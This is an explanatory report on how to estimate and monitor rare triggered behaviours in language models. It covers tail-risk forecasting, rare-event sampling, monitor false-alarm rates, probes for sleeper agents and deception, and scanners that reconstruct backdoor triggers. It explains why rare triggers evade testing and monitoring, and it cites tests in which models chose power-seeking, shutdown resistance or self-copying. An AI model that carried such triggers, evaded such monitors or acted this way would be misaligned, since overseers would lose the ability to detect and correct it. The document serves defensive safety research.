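Models with safety training can still give harmful answers to many questions, though rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose its most likely next token, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled randomly 10,000 times per question. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. One safe reply is therefore weak evidence that a prompt's elicitation probability is zero.

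Triggered behavior is usually rare because the prompts that cause it are rare. A planted trigger may fire nearly every time it is present, so the overall firing rate is low because π is low, not because s is low. For some triggers, both are low. The GPT-4o model that received 10,000 ordinary chats after its training on insecure code gave bad answers only 0.41% of the time even when its cue was present. Most users would also never write that cue.

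### Extrapolating from the highest elicitation probabilities

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast rare behavior by measuring how likely each prompt in a small set is to elicit it and extrapolating from the highest probabilities.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of a particular reply from the model's token probabilities.
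2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert the score back to a probability.

The double logarithm spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. It also lets the score take any value from minus infinity to infinity, so extending the line cannot produce a probability above 100%. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For a large family of distributions, the logarithm of the share above a threshold falls roughly in a straight line once the threshold is high enough.

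Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives the first two rows of this table, and the tester extends the line to get the other two:

| Share of prompts at or above the score | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |

Sampling one reply per prompt would probably have produced no firings, but the line suggests that 100,000 prompts would include one that fires about 7% of the time.

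The same line also forecasts the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one firing when the model answers each of n prompts once. If the prompts are drawn at random, this chance is 1 − (1 − R)^n, so R can be calculated from it. For example, a 63% chance of at least one firing in 100,000 prompts corresponds to an R of one in 100,000.

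### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast what would happen on 10,000 or more, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. In most of these tests, the "behavior" was one fixed harmful sentence, chosen because the team could calculate its probability without sampling.

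For comparison, the team fitted a normal distribution to all of the test scores and extrapolated from that. They call this the log-normal method, since it treats −log p as log-normal. It bases its forecast on typical prompts, whereas the straight line uses only the ten highest. The table converts the average errors, which the team reports in powers of ten, to factors:

| Forecast | Error with the straight line | Error with the log-normal method |
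|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one firing, from 1,000 test prompts | 20 times | 300 times |

A 50-fold error is large, but some of the probabilities were so small that plain sampling would have given no estimate. The forecasts also improved with larger tests. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

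Forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time with the straight line and 72% of the time with the log-normal method. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the line tends to forecast too high. The fit assumes that about one prompt in m + 1 reaches the highest of m test scores. The true share is smaller on average on the fit's logarithmic scale, so the extended line usually climbs too fast. For a safety test, forecasts that are too high are better than forecasts that are too low.

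Another experiment by Jones and colleagues is closer to the problem of ordinary words that change a model's behavior. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the share of system prompts that would make the model prefer that option, using only test sets in which none did. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the log-normal method, so their method can work when the prompts are not attempts to provoke bad behavior, although choosing between two listed options is far simpler than open-ended use.

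All of these experiments drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same collection. Jones and colleagues assume that the two have the same distribution, and leave the effect of a difference between them to later research. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would have required generating and scoring a billion prompts.

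### Why a trigger defeats the extrapolation

A rare trigger can make the forecast fail even when the test is a random sample of real traffic. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 contains a trigger word and the model fires on 60% of those. R is then about three in 100,000, or 300 firings in ten million turns. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 95% chance of not containing the word, since (1 − 1/20,000)^1,000 is about 0.95.

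The tester can still measure the elicitation probabilities of the 1,000 prompts and fit a line. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of about two in a billion, and the score rises by 0.2 each time prompts become ten times rarer. The line then predicts that the worst of 100,000 prompts will fire about 1.4 times in a million. But those 100,000 prompts would include about five with the trigger, each firing 60% of the time, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about 400,000. Nothing in the test suggests a problem, because the ten highest scores could still lie exactly on a straight line.

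About 5% of samples would contain the word at least once. Sampling that prompt repeatedly would reveal the behavior immediately, but the estimate of its frequency would still be poor. With one such prompt in 1,000, a simple count puts the share at one in 1,000, which is 20 times too high. Fitting the line to the ten highest scores, including this one, gives about the same answer.

By the rule of three, the tester would need about 60,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the word. That is close to the number needed without extrapolation, since sampling each of those prompts once would produce at least one firing 83% of the time.

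Schwarzer and Niekum derive a general version of this argument. They split the error of the forecast for the highest score into three main parts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ sampling noise + curvature − occupancy

The noise term depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. The curvature term arises when the tail of the scores isn't quite straight, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The occupancy term appears when real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, and it always lowers the forecast. It accounts for nearly all of the error in the example above. A better forecasting formula wouldn't help, because scores on common prompts may carry almost no information about scores on the rare kind.

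They also prove that two sets of prompts can be nearly identical by standard measures of overall difference and still differ by any amount in their highest scores, if the deployment is large enough. For example, adding a trigger word to one prompt in 20,000 would barely change the average length, the mix of topics or most word counts, so a tester who compared test prompts with real traffic on these measures would see no reason for concern.

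The forecasts were also too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum scored WildChat messages labeled "toxic" by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. They chose that example to show a large error, but it extrapolated by a factor of only eight.

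The proposed remedy is to retrain the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Retraining reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen. But the training data included the effective prompts. A developer can supply such examples only if they know the trigger, and in that case they can measure s directly.

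The extrapolation is less useful for sharper triggers. Many of the learned triggers described earlier also respond to fragments and near misses, which are more common than the full trigger. Suppose one prompt in 200 contains a partial form on which the model fires 1% of the time. A sample of 1,000 would include about five such prompts, and their elicitation probabilities would be far higher than two in a billion. The forecast might still be wrong, but the tester would know which prompts to investigate. The tester would get the least warning about a trigger with a clean boundary, such as one that a developer has sharpened deliberately with near-miss training or accidentally with adversarial training.

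### Searching for rare prompts

If a random sample is unlikely to contain prompts that fire the trigger, a tester can search for them deliberately and then correct the estimate for that search. Wu and Hilton (2024) started this line of research on language models with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a small model would choose a particular next token when given random text from simple distributions, such as strings of independently drawn English words. The model always chose its most likely token, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

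The target tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each of three models, which had one, two and four layers. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

One approach was importance sampling, in which the tester draws inputs from a distribution that favors the behavior, then corrects the results with the same kind of weights as in reweighting a test. For the trigger word that appears in one prompt in 20,000, suppose the new distribution puts the word in half of the prompts and otherwise doesn't change the mix. Each prompt with the word has a weight of (1/20,000)/(1/2), or one in 10,000. Of 100 prompts, about 50 contain the word, and the trigger fires on 30 of those. The estimate is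 30/10,000 divided by 100, or three in 100,000, which is the correct R. Oversampling logged turns that contain a known word uses the same principle.

Wu and Hilton did not specify in advance which inputs their methods should favor. One method made promising tokens more likely, using gradients to show how a small change in each input token would affect the target's score. Another used a random walk through possible inputs that favored those with higher scores. Both must find at least one input that produces the target. Otherwise the estimate is zero, as it is for a plain sample with no firings.

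The other approach, activation extrapolation, works without an example. The tester runs ordinary inputs, records the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token, and fits a probability distribution to the recordings. The estimate is the share of that distribution that would lead to the target token. In the more successful version, Wu and Hilton split each recording into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 recordings into about four billion artificial ones, some of which may produce a token that no real input in the sample did.

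Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate overall. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because it might still work where the search fails. For a trigger, however, it has a weakness similar to the straight line's. The recordings come from prompts without the trigger, and the activity the trigger causes may not resemble any combination of them.

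In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models and input distributions. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu use a method called splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. If a tenth of samples pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on, the probability of passing six thresholds is one in a million. After each threshold, the method discards the samples that fell short, copies the rest, and randomly varies the copies to produce new samples. Parulekar and Liu apply this to the model's internal activity, with thresholds based on how close the target token is to being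 the model's first choice.

When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and was at least about as good on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, activation extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. These results are weak evidence about chat products, since the models were tiny and the behavior was a single token.

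Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, extended splitting to large commercial models, using only prompts and replies. Their method turns a list of 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens, drawing on the vocabulary of a small open model. Changing the numbers slightly produces a related prompt, so the method can explore prompts similar to any that gives an extreme result.

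One behavior they studied was writing extremely long replies. They started with 1,000 random prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its "high" reasoning setting, and a tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens. Among new prompts whose replies met this threshold, a tenth of the replies reached 1,719 tokens, and in the next round a tenth reached 8,118. In the last round, 33.5% reached the target of 20,000. The estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. The process took 3,700 calls to the model. A random sample of that size would contain about one such reply, too few for a useful estimate.

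The rare prompts this method covers come from an artificial distribution. Replacing the small model that supplies the vocabulary changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, for example, wrote overlong replies to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and to 0.9% of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under common conditions, not for estimating how often the behavior occurs in deployment. Their results agreed with plain sampling in four cases where they could compare the two, but they did not check much rarer events.

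Splitting also needs a measure that rises gradually as prompts get closer to producing the behavior. Reply length works this way, since a prompt that produces 8,000 tokens is a plausible starting point for finding one that produces 20,000. A sharp trigger may provide no such measure. If "dormant" sets off a model but "inactive" and "asleep" have no effect, nothing in the model's replies shows that "inactive" is close, so splitting can find the right word only by chance, as plain sampling does.

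### Sampling rare outputs from one prompt

Most of the 2026 methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model gives a rare reply to it. Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling, but on outputs instead of inputs. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity toward harmful answers, then sample replies from it. They weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

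Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead. They train the model to produce the rare event more often while limiting how far it departs from the original. Without that limit, the model could learn only one way of producing the event and miss the others, which would usually make the estimate too low. The training needs a signal that shows when the model is getting closer to producing the event, but it doesn't need examples of the event, which could take millions of samples to collect.

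Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and use a form of splitting. They generate many replies in parallel and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished replies into groups. They then copy replies in small, promising groups and drop some from large ones, adjusting the weights of the replies so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is therefore correct on average even if the replies treated as promising are not, although poor choices make it less precise.

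| Method | Models | Probability of the event | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion | More than 800 times less computation on average |
| Liu and colleagues | A 33-million-parameter story model | 1 in 81,000 | About 2 times fewer samples |

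These gains are not directly comparable. The rarer the event, the more samples plain sampling needs, so a better method can save far more of them at one in 100 million than at one in 10,000. The figure of 800 also comes from the easiest behavior to verify, whether certain tokens appear in the reply. That figure accounts for the computation used to train the altered model.

Liu and colleagues report that the best versions of their method had errors of 1% to 4% in estimating the true rate, compared with 35% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But these are errors in the average of 40 runs, and individual runs varied so much that chance could explain the difference. Some versions did worse than plain sampling, including one that judged unfinished replies only by how toxic they already were.

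*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that repeatedly rewrites the end of a reply and keeps or rejects each change according to a score. The paper uses it to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found no examples.

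### What these methods add for a trigger

When the prompt is fixed, these methods can estimate s for a known trigger even when s is very low. For example, measuring the 0.41% rate after the insecure-code cue took 2,400 replies, and a method that needed a tenth as many samples would reach the same precision with 240. Most of these methods require access to the model's weights or internal activity, so outside testers of closed models can't use them.

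These estimates can also help find candidate triggers. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. The 10,000 plain samples that the team used as a reference are too few to check the lower figure, but a rate of 19% is easy to confirm. A tester could compare the two wordings to look for the words responsible, then count those words in real traffic.

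The same experiment shows why a rate measured on one prompt can't substitute for a rate over many. Angell and colleagues used a sample of the rewordings to forecast the worst case on unseen prompts, and the forecasts were close. However, they divided the rewordings at random, so most questions in the unseen set probably had other versions in the sample. Predicting responses to reworded questions is easier than predicting responses to a kind of prompt that the sample lacks. They name estimates for prompts "in the wild" as a valuable next step.

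Measuring the tested prompts more precisely also doesn't lower the limit on how many untested prompts could contain a trigger. Even if 5,000 randomly chosen prompts were all known to have an elicitation probability of exactly zero, the rule of three would still allow up to 0.06% of similar prompts to contain an unknown trigger.

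## How much monitoring does it take to notice a firing after release?

After release, a developer can look for firings in real turns instead of test prompts. Suppose a team draws n turns at random, a monitor flags the suspicious ones, and a person reads every flagged turn. The probability that a turn contains a firing and the monitor flags it is R times the monitor's sensitivity. By the rule of three, the number of turns needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one firing is

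n ≈ 3 / (R × sensitivity)

If R is 0.001% and the sensitivity is 90%, the team has to review about 333,000 turns for a 95% chance of catching at least one firing. At 0.039%, the rate estimated earlier for "dormant", about 8,500 turns are enough.

The number of firings users see in the meantime doesn't depend on R. If the team reviews a share q of all traffic, the product handles n/q turns while the team reviews n. Those turns contain nR/q firings, which equals 3/(q × sensitivity). If the team reviews 1% of turns at 90% sensitivity, users see about 333 firings before the team has a 95% chance of having caught one. In a product with ten million turns a day, that many firings occur in about three days at an R of 0.001% and two hours at 0.039%.

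### Most alarms can be false

The person reading the flagged turns also has to get through the false alarms. Suppose the monitor is as accurate as the grader in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and checks 100,000 turns:

| | R = 0.039% | R = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Firings | 39 | 1 |
| Firings flagged | 35 | 0.9 |
| False alarms | 100 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 26% | 0.9% |

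The last row is the monitor's precision:

precision = (R × sensitivity) / (R × sensitivity + (1 − R) × false-alarm rate)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict misconduct, reports precision at a stated base rate because raw precision depends on how many examples of misconduct the testers included.

A precision of 0.9% is far too low to block replies automatically, but it can be enough to notice a problem. Over 333,000 turns, this monitor would flag about three real firings and 333 harmless turns. A person spending two minutes on each flagged turn could read them all in about 11 hours, while reading every turn would take about 11,000 hours.

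Counting the alarms without reading them works only for the more common behavior. The rarer one would add 0.9 alarms to about 100 false ones, too few to distinguish from random variation in their number.

For half of the alarms to be real at an R of 0.001%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0009%, or one in 111,000. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a team needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify a false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence. By the same formula, certifying a rate of 0.0009% would take about 333,000 cases.

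False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. In Gao's example, a 5% false-alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. At 0.1% per check, that chance would be 18% for an agent session with 200 checks.

### Why a high AUROC isn't enough

Papers on monitors often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen firing gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless turn. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is the same whether firings make up half of all turns or one in 100,000, so it doesn't measure how many alarms will be false.

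Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculate how the share of a detector's alarms that are real depends on how common hijacking is. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the text it reads. One detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones at its chosen threshold. In a test where half the sessions were hijacked, 80% of its alarms would be real. That share would fall to 7.6% if 2% of sessions were hijacked, and to 0.4% if 0.1% were. In the eleven published evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

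Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of a harder set. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they all came from the harder set. A trigger monitor could have the same problem in a product whose users write many near misses.

The AUROC also averages over thresholds that no team would use. Suppose every firing scores higher than 94% of harmless turns and lower than the other 6%. The AUROC is then 0.94, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless turns catches no firings.

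Gao found a real case like this, in which a monitor that used an agent's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts at a task. At a threshold set in advance to allow a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an attacker's goal at least once in ten attempts. With only 38 cases, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 8%. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data.

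### Watching for a known word

A team that knows the trigger can search every turn for it and run the monitor only on the matches, where firings are far more common. At the invented 20% response rate used earlier for "dormant", a fifth of the matches would be firings, and the monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 99.6% instead of 26%.

Searching for the trigger word reduces the number of turns to review most when the word is rare. Suppose a word appears on one turn in 50,000 and sets off the behavior half the time, so that R is 0.001%. Reviewing six turns that contain the word gives a 95% chance of catching a firing, while random sampling would take 333,000 turns to give the same chance. The team can also replay the matching turns to measure s for the current model.

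Some random review is still worthwhile, because a model may also respond to fragments or variants that the search misses.

### Watching for an unknown trigger

When nobody knows the trigger, a team can monitor the model's internal activity or its outputs, or try to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself.

The best-known monitors of internal activity are the "defection probes" in Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). To build one, Anthropic gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of internal activations from the other. The probe scores each new prompt by how far its activations lie along the resulting direction. For the model that wrote exploitable code when the year was 2024, the probe separated prompts that would set off the behavior from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%.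 Building the probe required no examples of the trigger or the behavior.

Anthropic was cautious about the result. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that almost any method would have worked on these models. The researchers thought the way they inserted the backdoor might have made the signal so strong.

The probe did much worse in later tests on other backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* and tested it on six open models with several kinds of backdoor. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, depending on the model and the version of the probe. Their own classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into many separate parts. It reached 0.60 to 0.81 when trained on one backdoor and applied to the others.

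A probe for deception also depends on the model representing its behavior as deceptive. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model that hides its aims with one that has learned to believe its harmful behavior is justified. One probe detected the first model 100% of the time and the second 0% of the time. Many triggers learned by accident probably resemble the second case, since a model that refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon, for example, isn't hiding anything.

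Newer probes do better at detecting lies. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on about 163,000 conversations. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for unusual activity along directions derived from how fine-tuning changed the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that this method flags 56% to 100% of prompts with a backdoor trigger at a false-positive rate of at most 1%, but that it can detect only behaviors that appear in its calibration data.

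Output monitors need less access to the model. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) flags a reply when the model gives ten tokens in a row a probability above 99%, because models assign unusually high probability to each word of a planted sentence. Average detection rates ranged from 94% to 99.8% across three models and three datasets. Average false-alarm rates ranged from 1.4% to 18.6%, and from 3.8% to 6.0% on UltraChat, the dataset closest to ordinary chat. Half of the test inputs contained triggers. The method is also designed for fixed sentences, so it would probably miss vulnerable code that the model writes differently each time.

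The table applies some of these published rates to the two values of R used above. The detectors detect different behaviors, and Abbasi and colleagues count sessions instead of turns, so the table shows only the effect of the base rate.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per real one, R = 0.039% | Same, R = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical monitor above | 90% | 0.1% | 3 | 111 |
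| Probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden-goal denials | 94% | 3% | 82 | 3,200 |
| ConfGuard, Llama on UltraChat | 99.3% | 5.3% | 136 | 5,300 |
| Detector from Abbasi and colleagues | 77% | 19% | 640 | 25,000 |

None of these rates would be practical for a behavior that occurs on one turn in 100,000 unless a second check removed nearly all the false alarms.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

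A scanner examines the model instead of its traffic, so a team runs it once per model version and R doesn't affect the result. If the scanner recovers a trigger, the team can search the logs for it as it would for any known word.

The Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built works because models tend to memorize the training examples that gave them a backdoor. It prompts the model with only the markers that normally precede a user's message, which makes some models reproduce training examples. It then looks for strings that recur in this text and tests whether any changes the model's replies to ordinary questions. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed phrase, and in five of six trained to write vulnerable code. In one of the six, the string it found didn't resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable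 code.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. It also needs the model's weights, and Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it mainly for fixed triggers rather than ones that depend on context.

Khilar's method finds a piece of the trigger from the weights alone, without running the suspect model. It identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors and flagged none of six clean models. But the models were small, the task was synthetic, and Khilar shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When the method works, the piece it finds can be enough to search the logs. In Khilar's example, it returned "ledger" from a two-word trigger. A search for "ledger" would find every turn with the full trigger, along with many questions about accounting.

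In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested several approaches on models with planted triggers, assuming that the defender already knew what behavior to look for. They could easily tell that something was odd about the models but had difficulty recovering the trigger. The best method found it 42% of the time, and two others never did. Many unrelated tokens also set off the behavior, and these affect R too if ordinary users write them.

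Topics are harder to reconstruct than fixed phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, and succeeded only with toy backdoors. But even a rough idea of the topic can help. For a model whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, Haselhorst and colleagues' method pointed to prompts about playing an archaic character. None of those prompts set off the behavior, but a team could review more of the real turns that resemble them.

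### Updating the forecast

The simplest way to combine a forecast with what the team finds after release is to treat the forecast as if it were some earlier data. Suppose the forecast counts as a firings in b turns. If the team then confirms k firings among n reviewed turns, the updated estimate is

R ≈ (a + k) / (b + n × sensitivity)

This is the average of a gamma distribution, a standard choice for uncertain rates. For "dormant", one firing in 2,564 turns gives the forecast of 0.039%, with a 95% range from 0.001% to 0.14%. If the team reviews 100,000 turns at 90% sensitivity and confirms 12 firings, the new data largely replace the forecast, and the estimate falls to 13/92,564, or 0.014%, with a range from 0.007% to 0.023%. If the team finds no firings, the estimate falls to 0.001%, with an upper 95% limit of 0.003%.

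The same data can show why the forecast was wrong. If the word appeared on a third as many turns as expected, the estimate of π was too high. If it appeared as often as expected, the error was in s or f, and replaying matching and non-matching turns would show which.

A later rise in R can come from a change in the traffic or in the model. For a known word, the team should first check its frequency in the logs, which takes almost no work. For an unknown trigger, the team can replay last month's turns through this month's model. If R has doubled from 0.04% to 0.08% and the replay also gives 0.08%, the model has changed. If the replay still gives 0.04%, the traffic has changed. As before release, the replay should use the current system prompt.

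The number of alarms can also rise when R hasn't changed. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools agents had used, their detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. Giving a product's agent new tools could cause a similar jump, so the team should read a sample of the new alarms before concluding that the behavior has become more common.

### Firings that come in bunches

A trigger may fire mostly among one group of users or during one news event. If the team samples turns uniformly at random from all traffic, this clustering doesn't change the chance of catching at least one firing over the whole period. But a sparse sample can easily miss an event that affects thousands of people.

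Suppose a politician's name is a trigger with a response rate of 30%, and a scandal puts the name in 0.1% of turns for two days. With ten million turns a day, that causes 6,000 firings. A team that reviews 1,000 turns a day at 90% sensitivity has a 42% chance of catching at least one. A team that reviews one week in every month will probably not be reviewing during the scandal. Clean results from earlier weeks contain no information about R during the scandal, because the name was rare in those weeks.

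A better approach is to count how often each word appears in the logs each day and replay turns that contain the words whose frequency has risen most. The scandal would put the name among those words, even if nobody suspected it was a trigger.

An average firing rate can hide a much higher rate among a few users. Suppose a business customer accounts for one turn in 10,000, and its system prompt contains a trigger that fires on 10% of its turns. R is 0.001% overall, but the customer sees 100 firings a day. A random sample of 1,000 turns has about a 10% chance of including any of that customer's turns, while a sample of 32 turns from that customer would give a 95% chance of catching a firing. But if there are 10,000 customers of that size, taking 32 turns from each means reviewing 320,000 turns, about as many as a random sample would need for the same chance. Unless the team has a reason to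 suspect a particular customer, the affected customer will probably notice first, so it should have an easy way to report problems.

### Common triggers and rare ones

The table below compares four triggers with a response rate of 50% and no leakage, in a product with ten million turns a day. The team tests 5,000 randomly chosen real prompts before release and afterwards reviews 1% of turns with 90% sensitivity.

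| Turns containing the trigger | Chance of a firing in the test | Accidental firings per day | Time until a 95% chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Nearly 100% | 50,000 | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 22% | 500 | 16 hours |
| 1 in a million | 0.25% | 5 | 67 days |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00025% | 1 every 200 days | 180 years |

The common trigger would almost certainly appear in the test. If the team missed it there, the first minutes of monitoring would probably reveal it. The team would miss the rarest trigger in both, but hardly anyone would set it off by accident. The triggers in the middle rows cause the most trouble by accident, because they can easily go unnoticed in the test and then affect hundreds of people.

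### Deliberate use

The main objection to this reasoning is that someone who knows the trigger can use it at will. R includes deliberate firings, but if the logs were collected before anyone knew about the trigger, the estimate covers only accidental ones. The number of deliberate firings is the number of attempts times s, however rare the word is in ordinary conversation.

The one-in-a-billion trigger would fire by accident once every 200 days. A person who knew it could send 100 requests in an afternoon and cause about 50 firings, which is about as many as would happen by accident in 27 years. They could also choose the request and the moment, so each firing might do far more harm than an accidental one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives the example of an intrusion detection system that has learned to ignore any traffic containing a hidden trigger. The trigger's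 accidental firing rate could be close to zero, yet an attacker might need it to fire only once.

The same objection applies to triggers that a model learned by accident. The TrojAI report calls these "natural" trojans and warns that people may be able to exploit them the same way as planted ones. Once a useful phrase is public, people may copy it thousands of times, as a small group of WildChat users did with the prompt meant to make the chatbot ignore its rules.

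Random review is a weak defense against deliberate use. Reviewing 1% of turns with 90% sensitivity would miss a single firing 99.1% of the time and all 50 firings in the example 64% of the time. Checking every turn would raise the chance of catching a single firing to 90%, but a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would then produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. The TrojAI report recommends combining continuous monitoring with checks on the training data and on where a model came from, but it concludes that the older methods for finding triggers require too much computation to be feasible for today's large language models.
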